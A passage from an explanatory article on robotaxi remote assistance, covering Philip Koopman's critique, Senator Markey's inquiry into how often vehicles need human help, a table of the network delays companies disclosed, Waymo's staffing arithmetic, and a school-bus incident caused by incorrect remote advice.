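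Several crashes described earlier support Koopman on this point. Zoox's software made an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car leaving a driveway, and two Waymos wrongly predicted how the same towed pickup would move. A system that is confident in a wrong prediction has no trigger for requesting help.

Koopman goes too far when he attributes every robotaxi incident in the news to a failure of one of the four conditions. A dog that runs out from behind a van may leave the car less than half a second to react, so no assistant could help, however well the system worked. He also counts nearly any mistake as an edge case, on the grounds that it shows the training was inadequate, so his claim that edge cases are important is partly true by definition.

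### What companies disclose about remote help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say* reports that the companies treated the figure as confidential business information, and that Waymo said improvements had "materially reduced" its vehicles' requests for help.

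Most of the companies did disclose network delays. The last column shows how far a car travels at 25 mph during the delay:

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | 1.7 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 milliseconds | 2.8 m |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst | 1.1 to 1.6 m; 5.6 m |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | 2.2 m |
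| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | 3.4 m, 0.9 m |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | 3.7 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | – |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but there is no equivalent limit for remote advice. For a stopped car, these delays matter much less than the time a person needs to understand the scene. Koopman thinks this could take tens of seconds or longer. Waymo told Markey in a letter quoted by The Verge that the interactions "typically last only seconds". Both could be right, since Koopman is describing complex situations and Waymo typical ones.

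Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit on how much human help its cars can receive. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, one for every 43 vehicles, and together they work about 42 million seconds a week. The cars drive four million miles in that time, so the assistants have just over 10 seconds per mile. They could answer at most about one request per mile if each took 10 seconds, or about one every six miles if each took a minute.

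The true rate is probably much lower, because assistants have to be free when a call comes and some handle emergencies instead. But the staffing figures alone aren't enough to tell whether a Waymo needs help several times a day or once a month.

Particle News reports that, according to Waymo, the company's cars resolve most requests for help themselves before a person responds. If so, the cars often send requests that turn out to be unnecessary, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show how often they fail to send one when they should.

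The companies say that their software does the driving and that remote staff only advise it. Waymo says its assistants don't monitor the cars continuously and that the software can reject their suggestions. Zoox says its robotaxis would not follow guidance that conflicts with what is on the road. Tesla's staff can also drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph.

According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software did not catch the assistant's mistake. This case shows that bad advice can affect what the car does, but not how often that happens. The car did ask for help, so the failure was in Koopman's fourth condition rather than his first.

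Koopman also worries about many cars asking for help at once, for example during a power cut. If 500 of Waymo's cars sent requests together and each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need about three and a half minutes to reach the last one. A stopped car can usually wait that long, though it may block an ambulance or a lane of traffic.
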